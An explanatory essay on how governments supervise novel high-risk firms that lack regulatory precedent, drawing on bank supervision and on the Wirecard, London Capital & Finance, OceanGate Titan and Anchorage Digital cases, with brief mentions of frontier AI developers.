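# Supervising novel high-risk firms that have no regulatory precedent

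## What supervisors do, and why firms without precedent are hard to supervise

Supervision is the continuing oversight of particular firms by officials who can demand non-public information and judge how to act on it, whereas regulation means making general rules that bind all firms of a kind. Banks are the oldest and best-documented case. Some US states began supervising them in the early 1800s, and the federal government followed in 1863. Governments also supervise nuclear power plants, aviation and drug makers, where the firm knows far more about its own dangers than an official could learn from outside.

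Most supervised firms resemble other firms. An examiner reviewing a small mortgage lender can draw on the records of many others, including ones that failed. A novel firm is one whose business fits no existing regulatory category, so it has no tailored rules, loss history or peer group. The first banks built around cryptocurrency were novel firms, and so are frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

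### Two powers, and what sets them apart from inspection

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervision as a combination of access and discretion. Access means that supervisors may read internal documents, observe meetings, question employees at any level and ask for more data, all without opening an investigation into suspected wrongdoing. Discretion means that they may decide how to respond to what they learn, whether by offering informal advice, requiring a change, holding up a product or starting formal proceedings. The two are hard to separate in practice because, as the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out, an official who can ask for more than the standard reports must use judgement in choosing what to ask for.

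Bank ratings give some evidence that the access matters. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) divide a supervisor's rating of a bank into public information, private information from examinations and confidential reports, and the examiner's judgement in weighing them. They built a model that predicts ratings from public data alone, and Beyhaghi (2026), presenting the work, put its accuracy at 70 to 80 percent. Actual ratings were closer to the predictions when examiners had less private access, for instance when they worked off-site or their office was more than 50 miles from the bank. We would expect this if examiners learn something inside the bank that the public does not know. Private information probably does not explain the whole gap between predicted and actual ratings, since the same study found that some examiners are consistently harsher than others.

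Workplace and building inspectors also go inside firms, where they check what they find against a written standard. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, treats such work as a form of rule enforcement. He includes part of a bank examiner's job in this category, because someone has to open the loan files to see whether the collateral is worth what the rules require. The more distinctive part of the job is pressing a bank to change a practice that no statute or regulation forbids. The bank usually agrees, although most of what examiners tell it isn't binding. Supervisors can also turn to enforcement, in the sense of formal orders and penalties, and Tarullo grants that the line between enforcement and supervision has never been sharp.

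Wills warns that this much discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions, too much deference to the industry, and uncertainty among firms about how to comply. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article that Wills's essay summarises, therefore recommends supervision only where no other approach can achieve the objective and the objective outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion.

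### Why bank rules regulate a stand-in for risk

Tarullo's argument that banking is such a case starts from the purpose of bank rules. Bank failures hurt people other than the bank's owners, so governments want fewer of them. But they don't aim for zero, because a bank that took no risk would hold only government bonds and make no loans. Policymakers therefore accept some risk of failure in exchange for more credit, and want to keep that risk at a chosen level.

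Regulators cannot directly limit a bank's risk of failure. An environmental regulator can limit the soot from a chimney and then measure it, but a bank regulator that capped the risk of failure at 1 percent would have no way to measure whether a bank complied. Regulators instead use a proxy measure, a quantity they can observe and regulate in place of the risk itself. The main one is capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators assign each type of asset a risk weight, based mostly on how that type has performed in the past, and banks must hold more capital against assets with higher weights.

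Credit lines show how a proxy can stop tracking the risk it stands for. A credit line is a bank's promise that a customer may borrow up to a set amount when it wishes. Under the first international capital rules, which US agencies adopted, an unused line of more than a year counted at 50 percent of its size, and a line of up to a year counted at zero. At the 8 percent minimum capital ratio that then applied, a $100 million unused line to an ordinary company required $4 million of capital ($100 million × 0.5 × 0.08) if it ran for more than a year, and none if it was shorter. Banks began to write many lines that ran for just under a year.

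No bank had broken a rule. But regulators had presumably based the zero weight on experience with short lines of all lengths, from a few days upwards, and a customer is more likely to draw on a line that stays open longer. Once banks bunched their lines at the long end of that range, the average short line was riskier than those the regulators had considered. Economists call this the Lucas critique, the principle that a pattern in past behaviour may not survive a policy that relies on it. The public could not see the shift, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York saw it and reported it.

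Regulators have since put charges on all committed lines. Tarullo presents as hearsay that some banks now offer formally uncommitted lines with a quiet assurance that they will honour them anyway. If this is true, only someone with access to the bank would find out, because banks do not formally report uncommitted lines to their regulators.

A bank can also undermine a proxy without trying to. The risk weight on a mortgage is based on the assumption that the lender checked that the borrower could pay, so the weight is too low if the lender was careless. A bank's own risk model may also contain a mistake. Before the 2008 crisis, mortgage securities with a top credit rating and an insurer's guarantee carried very low weights. Then house prices fell, and some of the insurers could not pay. Two features of banking make these problems worse: poor loans can perform well until a downturn, so mistakes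 build up unseen, and a bank can move money into a new line of business much faster than a manufacturer can retool a factory.

So supervisors look for banks that satisfy the proxy but are still dangerous. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, reported capital ratios well above the minimum shortly before it failed in 2023. Tarullo also argues that where a rule applies, supervisors should protect the level of safety it was meant to deliver, but should not quietly raise it. Where no rule applies, as is the case for nearly every question about a novel firm, supervisors have to balance useful activity against danger themselves, preferably with guidance from the heads of their agency.

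Bank supervisors in the United States started out with few legal powers. The National Banking Act of 1863 let the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charter national banks and close any that broke the statute's conditions, such as the duty to back their banknotes with government bonds. Closure was too drastic for most breaches, so examiners used the threat of it instead, and asked banks to drop practices that were imprudent but legal. If a bank refused, the OCC had a legal response only if the bank had also broken the statute and the Comptroller was willing to close it. Congress added milder remedies much later, including orders to stop unsafe practices in 1966 and wider money penalties in 1978. Capital ratios were only guidelines until 1985. On Tarullo's reading, the national balance between more credit and fewer failures in the 1960s was the combined result of examiners' decisions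 about individual banks.

Tahyar (2025) described the early period differently in testimony to Congress, saying that the first examiners' tasks were largely quantitative, with less need for accountability, while examiners now make highly discretionary judgements about governance and management. I doubt the two accounts conflict as much as they seem to.

An examiner could spend the day counting notes and bonds and still have wide discretion over a bank whose holdings fell short. Tahyar's contrast bears on how closely supervisors should be watched, but it doesn't change the fact that discretion came before the detailed rules. According to a review in American Affairs, Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta, whose history of US supervision both Tahyar and Tarullo cite, believe that supervision can't be reduced to a single purpose.

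### The instruments

A licence, which US banking law calls a charter, is permission to operate, and a supervisor can attach conditions to it. Later approvals give supervisors similar influence over a firm. Tarullo observes that a bank waiting for permission to merge may be unusually diligent about fixing its problems.

In an examination, officials review a bank's records, test its controls and question its staff, on-site or remotely. The largest US banks have dedicated teams of supervisors who monitor them all year.

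Examiners give each bank a CAMELS rating, generally once a year. The rating covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to meet withdrawals and other payments as they fall due) and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5. A poor score raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and can require it to seek approval for new directors and senior managers. US agencies adopted the system in 1979 and added sensitivity to market risk in 1996 (Mondaq, *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions To The CAMELS Rating System*, 2026). On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC, the council that coordinates the US bank supervisors, announced the first comprehensive revision in 30 years (FFIEC, 2026). The revision keeps the basic structure and ties the scores more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's finances. The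 member agencies have yet to adopt it.

A matter requiring attention is a formal finding that a bank's board must correct a weakness. Since 2 November 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, have applied a narrower test for issuing one, set out in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). Unless the bank has broken a banking law, its conduct must be contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and must either have already caused material financial harm or be reasonably expected to harm the bank's finances or the insurance fund. Examiners can still raise lesser concerns as "supervisory observations", which the bank need not act on. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine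 "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

Enforcement orders are legally binding. The usual form is a cease-and-desist order, which the agencies can issue for a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound practice". Under the new rule, a practice that has not yet done material harm counts as unsafe or unsound only if it is likely to. This standard is stricter than the one for a matter requiring attention.

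No agency can use all of these on every firm with equal force. Risk-based supervision means giving each firm attention in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm it could cause.

### What a novel firm lacks

In the spring of 2023 three US regional banks failed and the Swiss bank Credit Suisse needed a rescue. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, concluded in its *Report on the 2023 banking turmoil* that rules are static and assume banks have broadly similar businesses. Rules can therefore miss the risks of a novel or outlier business model and give supervisors and the public "false comfort". They can also leave supervisors without the standing to step in until a bank crosses a limit, which may be too late. The Committee wanted supervisors to use judgement earlier, but admitted that in some countries they lack a clear legal basis for acting against a bank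 that meets every requirement. The Financial Stability Institute's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026) repeats the advice to look beyond regulatory ratios and engage early with outliers.

The banks that failed in 2023 were easier to supervise than a novel firm is. They were outliers in an old industry, and supervisors could judge them against decades of data on deposits and interest rates. A novel firm has no loss history, no peer group, no thresholds that fit it and no examiners trained on its business.

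Regulators cannot calibrate a proxy without a loss history. A risk weight summarises how an asset has performed, and there is little to summarise for an asset that has never been through a bad year. Tarullo thinks regulators may sensibly wait for experience with a new product before they set numbers for it, and would have supervisors oversee it in the meantime. But the lack of a loss history also hampers supervisors. Risk-based supervision needs some estimate of how likely and how large a harm is, and an examiner who wants an order has to show that harm is likely. When the business is new, both the estimate and the examiner's case are open to dispute.

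Supervisors most commonly spot trouble by comparing a firm with its peers, and a firm without precedent has none. All four banks in the Basel Committee's report stood out from their peers in some respect, such as their customers, growth or balance-sheet structure. Supervisors also cannot run a horizontal examination, which reviews one question across several firms at once. The lack of peers creates a legal difficulty too, because "generally accepted" standards presuppose a group of firms that accept them. When the agencies consulted on the new US test, some commenters asked what the phrase would mean for novel activities. In the final rule, OCC (2026) and the FDIC declined to codify a list and left the matter to examiners' judgement, "based on objective facts and sound reasoning". They added that they expect more of a bank as the risks of its activities rise. Examiners can also borrow standards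 from related businesses, since some practices, such as keeping accurate records, are prudent in any business. For whatever is new about the firm, the examiner has to justify a standard and apply it in the same finding.

Thresholds can miss a risky firm without anyone noticing. US liquidity and stress-testing rules apply only to larger banks, and a 1991 law obliges supervisors to act as a bank's capital falls through set categories. These triggers work when danger grows with the balance sheet or shows up as lost capital. A small firm whose danger lies elsewhere, in its technology or in one volatile group of customers, may never set them off. The test for a matter requiring attention has a similar gap. Harm to outsiders counts only if it in turn affects the bank's own finances or the insurance fund, or if the bank has broken a banking law.

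The shortage of trained examiners weakens both of the powers that define supervision. The FFIEC runs schools for examiners, but a school needs past cases to teach from. An examiner who does not know a business may have the right to see its documents without knowing which to request, and will find it hard to tell a sound explanation from one that is merely fluent. An examiner's temperament probably also matters more when the firm is novel, since examiners already differ in severity when they rate ordinary banks under a common system. Wills regards supervision as a way for government to build the missing expertise, which is a fair argument for starting early, but it also means the first examiners will have to learn much of the business while they are judging the firm.

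## Deciding whether a novel firm falls under supervision

An examiner can't demand anything from a firm until someone has decided that the firm is inside the perimeter, the legal boundary around the firms and activities a regulator oversees. The answer is obvious for an ordinary bank, but a novel firm often settles the question itself by choosing how to describe its business and which licences to apply for. Officials who accept that description without checking it are still making a perimeter decision.

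### The options and what they cost

Officials can leave the firm outside supervision. This has no immediate downside for them, and the gap in the law may exist for a good reason. UK law, for example, lets a company sell its own bonds without a financial licence, so that ordinary businesses can raise money. *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation* (Gloster, 2020) describes how London Capital and Finance (LCF) used this exclusion to sell risky bonds to thousands of small savers. When a firm is wholly outside supervision, officials usually have no routine access to its records. They tend to hear of trouble from journalists, former staff or customers who have lost money.

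Stretching an existing category to cover a novel firm is quick, requires no new law, and puts the firm under officials who already have powers and a budget. But legislators wrote the category's duties for different firms that pose different dangers. The firm also has an incentive to seek the category with the least demanding duties.

A special licence lets the regulator write duties that suit the business. It also gives official standing to a business nobody yet understands well, and someone has to check that licence holders meet the terms. The UK had a similar problem with a product category, the innovative finance ISA, a tax-free savings account introduced in 2016. London Capital & Finance (LCF) marketed its bonds in these accounts although they did not meet the legal requirements. The tax authority approved the companies that managed the accounts but did not check individual products.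 The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, said checking them was outside its remit. LCF's sales rose significantly once it could offer the tax break.

In a limited trial, often called a regulatory sandbox, the firm operates for a set period with a cap on its customers or volume while officials watch. The trial can provide some of what a novel firm lacks, such as a short record of losses and a few officials who know the business. Jason Neubauer, who chaired the US Coast Guard's inquiry into the loss of the Titan submersible, asked for "clear options for operators who are exploring new concepts", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Scathing report finds Titan sub disaster was preventable*. A trial could be one such option, but a cap on customers limits the harm only if the harm grows with the number of customers, and everyone aboard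 Titan died in a single dive.

Legislation can give officials powers they clearly lack, but it is slow, and legislators have to define a business before anyone has much experience of it. Gloster recommended that the UK Treasury consider regulating bonds like LCF's, and expected this to need extensive consultation.

Widening the perimeter also spreads supervisors more thinly. The FCA oversaw 26,000 firms in 2014 and 59,000 in 2019, after it took over consumer credit regulation from another agency. It adopted a limited supervision strategy for the roughly 50,000 firms that were transferred. LCF was one of them, and it gained a more impressive regulator but received no proactive supervision.

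Firms and sellers can also move in response to a new boundary. In November 2019, the FCA stopped regulated firms from promoting speculative bonds. Industry participants told Gloster that the promotion then shifted to unregulated sellers. She did not investigate the claim, but the FCA said it shared the wider concern about such sellers.

The best choice depends mostly on how the firm could do harm. If its failures would be small and visible, officials can leave it unsupervised or run a trial, and correct a mistake later with little harm done. If the first serious failure could kill people or wipe out their savings, officials have a stronger case for stretching an existing category to cover the firm at once, even if it fits poorly, while legislators work on something better. Governments have begun to legislate for frontier AI developers, using revenue and computing thresholds to decide which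 companies are covered.

### Supervising an activity or a whole firm

Officials also have to decide how much of the firm to supervise. Central Banking's *Global big tech regulation needed, says BIS paper* draws the usual distinction between activity-based regulation, which constrains a particular activity no matter who carries it out, and entity-based regulation, which constrains the combination of activities within one firm. The choice between them largely determines which documents and people a supervisor can access.

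Activities can be riskier combined than apart, as in a bank. Holding money that customers may withdraw at any time is fairly safe if the money stays in cash, and making long loans is fairly safe if the lender has long-term funding. A firm that uses withdrawable deposits to fund long loans can suffer a run. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) observe in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* that such combinations underpin much of finance, which is why rules for financial stability centre on entity-based measures.

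New firms usually come under supervision through their individual activities. *Regulating big techs in finance* (Carstens, Claessens and colleagues, 2021) explains that a large technology company entering finance must hold a licence for each line of business, and sees scope for additional rules covering the company as a whole. Financial services made up only 11 percent of such companies' revenue at the time, according to GARP's *How to Regulate Big Tech*, so a supervisor who saw only the licensed lines would have seen little of the firm.

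Critics of entity-based rules usually object that two firms doing the same thing would face different requirements. Borio and his co-authors reply that neither entity-based nor activity-based rules need to create a level playing field when the aim is to contain risk to the whole financial system, since firms differ in how much of that risk they create. The abstract of *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* recommends using both, so that each covers the other's gaps. Ball and Ramakrishnan have proposed an entity-based approach for frontier AI developers.

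Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, also set out more drastic options for large technology companies. Finextra's *BIS boss says Big Tech financial rules are not fit for purpose* reports that these included banning them from regulated finance and segregating their financial business from the rest. Segregation makes the supervised part easier to examine, but it doesn't help the supervisor see what happens elsewhere in the group, as the Wirecard case illustrates.

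### Wirecard's bank and the rest of the group

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments for shops and websites. It described itself as a global technology group and owned a licensed bank. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, Germany's main share index.

On 1 February 2017 BaFin, the German financial regulator, and the Bundesbank, the central bank, concluded that the parent company was not a financial holding company under EU law. The European Central Bank later agreed. BaFin therefore had no power to intervene in the group as a whole, according to the chronology in *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) by ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority.

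BaFin could still examine the bank, and in July 2019 its inspectors spent three days there checking money-laundering controls. But most of Wirecard's reported profit came from outside the bank. Wirecard had no licence of its own to handle merchants' card payments outside the EU and said it used partner companies there, the largest in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Internal documents that the *Financial Times* described in April 2019 indicated that three partners had supplied about 95 percent of Wirecard's 2016 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. On 22 June 2020 Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion supposedly held in trust accounts probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency three days later.

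A special investigation that Wirecard commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG shows why it could matter whether a supervisor covers only the bank or the whole group. KPMG could verify that two partners had paid €85 million into accounts at Wirecard Bank, and a bank examiner could probably have traced those payments too. KPMG also asked for the trustees' bank statements for an account said to hold €1 billion, but Wirecard could not produce them. A supervisor of the whole group could have asked for the same statements years earlier. Even on the day Wirecard admitted the money was probably missing, BaFin's orders for daily liquidity reports and a special monitor applied to the bank.

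Group-wide powers might not have been enough. Wirecard's auditor, EY, approved its accounts every year up to 2018, and Wirecard gave it forged bank confirmations during the next audit. The German authorities could also see the accounts the group had to publish as a listed company, but they made poor use of them. A private body, FREP, examined such accounts first and relied on the company's cooperation, and BaFin could take over only in certain circumstances. ESMA reviewed this accounting work, but not the 2017 classification, and found that FREP had failed to select Wirecard for examination between 2016 and 2018 despite specific risks, and that BaFin had not asked it to.

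BaFin spent part of this period pursuing Wirecard's critics. In February 2019 it banned new bets against the company's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against market participants and two journalists. FREP took the ban as a sign that BaFin had grounds to doubt the allegations against Wirecard. BaFin told ESMA that FREP had misunderstood.

Both bodies disputed ESMA's conclusions. FREP replied that the law had equipped it to find accounting errors, not elaborate fraud by management, and that hindsight had distorted the review. BaFin said that it had been entitled to rely on FREP's work and that press coverage at the time had been mixed. The point about hindsight has some merit, although newspapers and a whistle-blower had made specific allegations by 2016. Germany ended the two-tier system with a 2021 law, and BaFin has been solely responsible for examining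 listed companies' accounts since the start of 2022.

### What London Capital and Finance did with its licence

The regulator already had the powers it needed in LCF's case. LCF held FCA permissions for regulated business that it did not conduct, and its October 2016 business plan listed £0 in revenue from regulated activities for 2015 and 2016. It sold bonds to the public and ostensibly lent the proceeds to companies. By December 2018 it had raised more than £237 million from 11,625 people. Administrators took over on 30 January 2019, and a year later they estimated that investors might get back as little as 25 percent.

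Many bondholders told Gloster's investigation that they would not have invested if the FCA had not authorised LCF. FCA call handlers sometimes reinforced this mistaken reliance on authorisation. They reassured some callers about the bonds because LCF was authorised, and a few wrongly told callers that the national compensation scheme covered their investments.

The FCA received many warnings about LCF. One person rang the FCA at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018 with detailed concerns. The team that checks advertisements raised problems with LCF's promotions on six dates in 2016 and 2017, each time as a separate matter. An official reviewing LCF's application for wider permissions received an anonymous letter alleging fraud, and later said that such allegations were "principally a matter for the police". In July 2018 a supervisor declined to pursue another set of allegations,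 noting that they concerned the firm's unregulated activities and were "within risk tolerance".

The FCA could have examined the bonds and acted on what it found, because the law required an authorised firm to be "fit and proper" in all its business. Its senior managers also knew about the danger. A November 2012 paper from its predecessor had described "halo issues", in which a firm's regulated status makes its other products seem more respectable than they are. The FCA's executive committee agreed principles for dealing with the perimeter in January 2013, but the work had stalled by April. A board paper of December 2018 still called the approach reactive. The FCA had entity-based powers, but its front-line staff thought in terms of activities, which a new statute would not have changed.

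The FCA pointed out that it had given the public a register of authorised firms and a website about scams. Gloster answered that the register gave no warning about unregulated products, and that LCF's entry on it had encouraged investors. She left open whether better supervision would have prevented particular losses, but thought it at least possible that the FCA would have stopped some of the money from going into LCF.

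The FCA accepted all nine recommendations addressed to it, which included training staff to look at a firm's business as a whole and passing on fraud allegations about unregulated activities. It had already begun publishing an annual report on its perimeter in 2019. The Treasury undertook to act on the other four recommendations and was reviewing the rules for bonds of this kind, according to FIN (2020). The Treasury Committee was less hopeful, and concluded in UK Parliament's *The Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* that the halo effect appears inevitable under the present perimeter. This seems right as long as a licensed firm can run a much larger unlicensed business, because customers will go on reading the licence as a guarantee even if training helps officials notice the problem sooner.

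### OceanGate and the research-vessel label

OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible of its own novel design. On 18 June 2023, Titan imploded during a dive, killing all five people aboard, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who had designed the vessel and was piloting it. The U.S. Coast Guard announced the findings of a two-year inquiry, with 17 safety recommendations, in *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025).

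The category at issue was the oceanographic research vessel, whose scientific staff US law does not treat as passengers. A submersible that qualifies can therefore avoid much of the inspection that a passenger vessel needs. The exemption makes sense for a university ship with researchers aboard. OceanGate's customers were tourists, but the company called them "mission specialists", and the U.S. Coast Guard's hearing exhibits include the crew agreement that OceanGate drew up for them in 2023. Cruising World's *Coast Guard: Titan Submersible Implosion Was Preventable* lists inconsistent use of the research-vessel label among the gaps that investigators found.

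The same exhibits include a Coast Guard note from 2018 on the scientific personnel of research vessels, so the agency was considering this category at least five years before the accident. They also include a March 2018 letter to OceanGate from the Marine Technology Society, a professional body.

An outside inspector would have had much to question at OceanGate. NTSB (2025), the US accident investigation agency's report, describes an inadequate engineering process and a flawed analysis of the sensor data that the company used to judge whether the hull was sound. It also found the voluntary guidance and US regulations for such vessels insufficient. The Scuba News' *OceanGate's Failures Led to Titan Tragedy, Says U.S. Coast Guard Report* (2025) reports that Coast Guard investigators also criticised international rules, which matter here because the wreck lies far out in the Atlantic.

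A better category might not have stopped Rush. WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company's CEO* reports that the inquiry found he ignored safety warnings and skirted regulations, and a determined operator could have looked for another flag or another port. A better category would at least have made the evasion plain and given officials a reason to step in before the dive. The investigators recommended requiring Coast Guard documentation for every US submersible on commercial or scientific dives and changing the research-vessel classification, but neither recommendation changes the law by itself.

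### Signs that a perimeter decision is wrong

The clearest sign that a novel firm should be supervised is that customers rely on a licence that does not cover what they are buying. Officials can look for this in the firm's advertisements and in the questions callers ask. The Financial Conduct Authority had concerns about London Capital & Finance's advertisements for almost three years before it intervened.

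Another sign is that a firm earns little or none of its income from the business it is licensed to do. LCF earned nothing from its regulated business, and Wirecard appeared to earn nearly everything outside its bank. Gloster accepted that a lack of regulated activity is not necessarily worrying in itself. LCF's should have caused concern because its unregulated business was large and growing fast.

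Officials should also be suspicious when a firm describes itself differently to different audiences. Wirecard called itself a technology group in its reports to investors, but BaFin told the finance ministry in May 2020 that Wirecard defined itself as a financial company for the purposes of money-laundering rules. OceanGate similarly called its paying customers "mission specialists", a job title that changed their legal position without changing what they had paid for.

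Confusion among the authorities about who is responsible for a firm is also a sign. In February 2020 the district government of Lower Bavaria told BaFin that it considered itself responsible for supervising Wirecard's compliance with money-laundering law. On the day Wirecard filed for insolvency, the Bavarian interior ministry said that the question was still unresolved and that the state government did not think the district was responsible. The tax authority and the FCA had a similar but less visible problem with LCF's savings accounts.

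These signs come from three disasters, and nobody has counted how many sound firms also show them. They justify reopening the perimeter decision but don't prove wrongdoing. Officials also need to repeat the check, because a correct decision can become wrong when a firm's business changes, as Silvergate's did when it turned from ordinary banking to crypto customers. The most useful figures to request each year are probably the shares of revenue, profit and customers that come from business outside the licence. LCF had already given the FCA the revenue figure in 2016.

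## Writing licence conditions where no rules fit

Officials often have to license a novel firm before anyone has written rules for its business. Licence conditions, which bind only that firm, can stand in for some of the missing rules. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency can enforce a written condition with the same powers it uses against a bank that breaks the law.

### From application to opening

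The OCC's *Evaluating Charter Applications From Financial Technology Companies* (2017) is a draft manual for firms that want to do part of a bank's business without taking deposits, but its main steps are those for any new national bank. The applicant first holds informal meetings with OCC staff, who identify what is novel about the proposal. It then files a business plan covering its risks, its capital and how it would close in an orderly way. The public has 30 days to comment. If the OCC doesn't deny the application, it grants preliminary conditional approval, which gives the organisers some assurance before they raise money and hire staff but does not let them open.

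This approval comes with requirements that the firm must meet before it opens and conditions that continue to bind it afterwards. Some apply to every new bank, and the OCC writes others for the particular applicant. The firm normally has 18 months to open. Towards the end, examiners check its preparations in a preopening examination. The OCC gives final approval by issuing the charter.

A novel firm needs its own conditions partly because the usual proxy measures may not fit it. Most of the property a trust bank looks after belongs to its customers and never appears on the bank's balance sheet, so capital ratios may produce a very low requirement for a firm that could lose a great deal. The OCC may then set a minimum using other measures, such as revenue. Some rules bind only insured banks by statute, and the OCC can use conditions to extend them to an uninsured bank.

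The manual called the process "iterative", but in June 2026 the OCC cautioned applicants against treating it that way and warned that the agency might return incomplete filings unprocessed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC's Recent Charter Approvals Signal Momentum for Digital-Asset Bank Charters* (2026). This should save staff time. However, officials learn what conditions a novel business needs partly by going back and forth with the applicant, so they will now have to do more of that learning before the firm files.

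### Anchorage's operating agreement

Anchorage holds cryptocurrency for institutional investors. South Dakota licensed it as a trust company in 2019, and on 13 January 2021 the OCC (2021) approved its conversion into a national trust bank, Anchorage Digital Bank. One condition was that the bank sign an operating agreement, a document in which a firm accepts enforceable conditions specific to itself. Despite its name, such a document isn't a contract, and the OCC's *Operating Agreement* with Anchorage binds only the bank.

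The agreement required Anchorage to keep at least $7 million of tier 1 capital, the core of the owners' money. It had to keep more if the ordinary standard for a well-capitalised bank was higher or the OCC asked for more. The fixed minimum guards against operating losses, theft and lawsuits, which a custodian can face even if it has few assets of its own.

At least half of the required capital had to be in liquid assets, such as cash, short-term insured deposits and US government debt due within 90 days. Otherwise, capital could exist on paper but be useless in an emergency, for instance because the bank had spent it on software or lent it to its parent. Money the parent owed the bank did not count. Liquid assets counted only to the extent that they exceeded what the bank had to repay to others.

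The bank also had to hold liquid assets worth $3 million or 180 days of operating expenses, whichever was greater. If a custodian fails, someone has to keep paying staff and suppliers while customers move their assets elsewhere. The operating expenses excluded non-cash charges such as depreciation.

For a bank with cash operating expenses of $40 million a year, 180 days of expenses come to about $19.7 million ($40 million × 180/365). Half of the $7 million capital minimum adds $3.5 million. The same assets may not count towards both requirements, so the bank needs about $23.2 million in eligible liquid assets, rather than the $19.7 million that would otherwise cover both. Only liquid assets beyond the bank's debts are eligible, so the owners have to supply nearly all of the $23.2 million, which is more than three times the capital minimum. The $3 million floor affects only a bank that spends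 less than about $6.1 million a year.

None of these amounts rises automatically with the value of the crypto in custody. A bank that doubled its customers' holdings without adding staff would face the same minimum, although a theft could cost its customers twice as much. The agreement relies on judgement instead, requiring the board to review capital and liquidity at least quarterly and raise more if the bank needed it.

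Anchorage's parent, Anchor Labs, had to sign two agreements promising the bank whatever capital and liquidity it needed to meet these minimums. The agreements address the risk that a young bank runs out of money before it makes a profit and its owner then abandons it. But the parent can keep that promise only if it has the money, and a crash in crypto markets could hurt parent and bank together, which is presumably why the bank also had to hold liquid assets of its own. The bank needed the OCC's consent to pay any dividend, so that the parent could not freely take money out. If the bank fell below its minimums, the OCC could use remedies that Congress had written for undercapitalised insured banks.

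The next group of clauses required the bank to remain a trust company and avoid any activity that would make it a "bank" under the Bank Holding Company Act. This keeps it from combining withdrawable deposits with commercial loans, but the Act's restrictions on a bank owner's other businesses generally don't apply to the parent as a result. The supervisor therefore sees the bank in detail and the rest of the group mostly through its dealings with the bank.

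Before departing significantly from its business plan, Anchorage also needed a supervisory non-objection, which is written confirmation that the regulator does not oppose the change. The bank had to give 30 days' notice and send its own assessment of whether its staff, capital and controls could handle the change. Any significant product that Anchorage was not offering when it converted counted as a departure, even if the original application had mentioned it. The risk is that officials license one business and end up supervising another, as happened at Silvergate. This is probably the most useful condition for a novel firm, because the regulator does not have to predict which new product will be dangerous.

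Other clauses protected the bank from its parent company. At least 40 percent of the directors had to be independent of both the parent and the bank's management. With only 40 percent of the seats, they could still be outvoted on ordinary business, but they had to form a majority of the audit committee. Any transaction with a sister company needed approval from a majority of the directors who had no ties to that company. For three years, the bank also needed the OCC's non-objection to new directors and senior executives, to reduce the risk of inexperienced or unsuitable people running it.

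The agreement is less specific on technology. Anchorage had to write a security programme, insure its digital-asset business and have an outside firm audit its crypto controls. These clauses address theft, outages and supplier failure, but they set no measurable standard for keeping customers' crypto safe, which was the most novel part of the business. The OCC could base the capital clauses on decades of bank practice, but it had nothing comparable for crypto custody.

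The bank also had to have a written anti-money-laundering programme within 60 days of the agreement taking effect, with customer checks, transaction monitoring and a qualified officer in charge. The agreement was to last three years, and the OCC could extend it by up to three more.

### The consent order of 2022

The money-laundering clause was the one that led to enforcement action. On 21 April 2022, 15 months after approving the conversion, the OCC (2022) issued a consent order, an enforcement order that the bank agrees to. It found that Anchorage had failed to adopt and implement an adequate compliance programme, which violated both the operating agreement and the law. According to Willkie (2022), the OCC's examination had found weak controls over customer checks and the monitoring of suspicious activity. The order imposed no fine but required Anchorage to set up a compliance committee,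 submit a plan to fix the problems and report its progress (Orrick, *OCC terminates 2022 consent order against federally chartered digital asset bank*, 2025).

The order ended on 18 August 2025, after 40 months. American Banker's *OCC terminates consent order against Anchorage Digital* reported that the bank had remedied the shortcomings. The OCC's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) gives a more general reason, that the bank's soundness and legal compliance no longer required the order. In its announcement, the OCC (2025) explained that it ends an order when a bank has complied with every article, or when the remaining articles have become outdated or been moved into a new order. It did not specify which applied to Anchorage.

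The conditions arguably worked. Anchorage said the OCC had identified the problems in 2021, within the bank's first year. Because the agreement spelled out what the programme must contain, officials could compare the bank with terms it had signed, without having to argue about what was prudent for a crypto custodian.

The argument that the conditions failed rests on timing. bankregblog (2022) noted in *The OCC and Anchorage Digital Bank* that Anchorage opened a week after its approval, but its agreement gave it 60 more days to bring its anti-money-laundering programme up to standard. The OCC also had to confirm that it did not object to the resulting plan or to the officer in charge. Yet in 2022 the OCC ordered Anchorage to appoint such an officer immediately. Either the bank had never filled the post acceptably or it had lost its officer, and in both cases it was serving customers without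 a safeguard that the OCC had considered essential.

bankregblog raised other possible explanations. The OCC had new leadership by 2022 and may have expected more than before, or Anchorage's programme may have suited its smaller business in 2019 and then not kept up with growth. The blog did not object in principle to approving a firm with work still to do, but asked whether the OCC had put too much of that work after opening.

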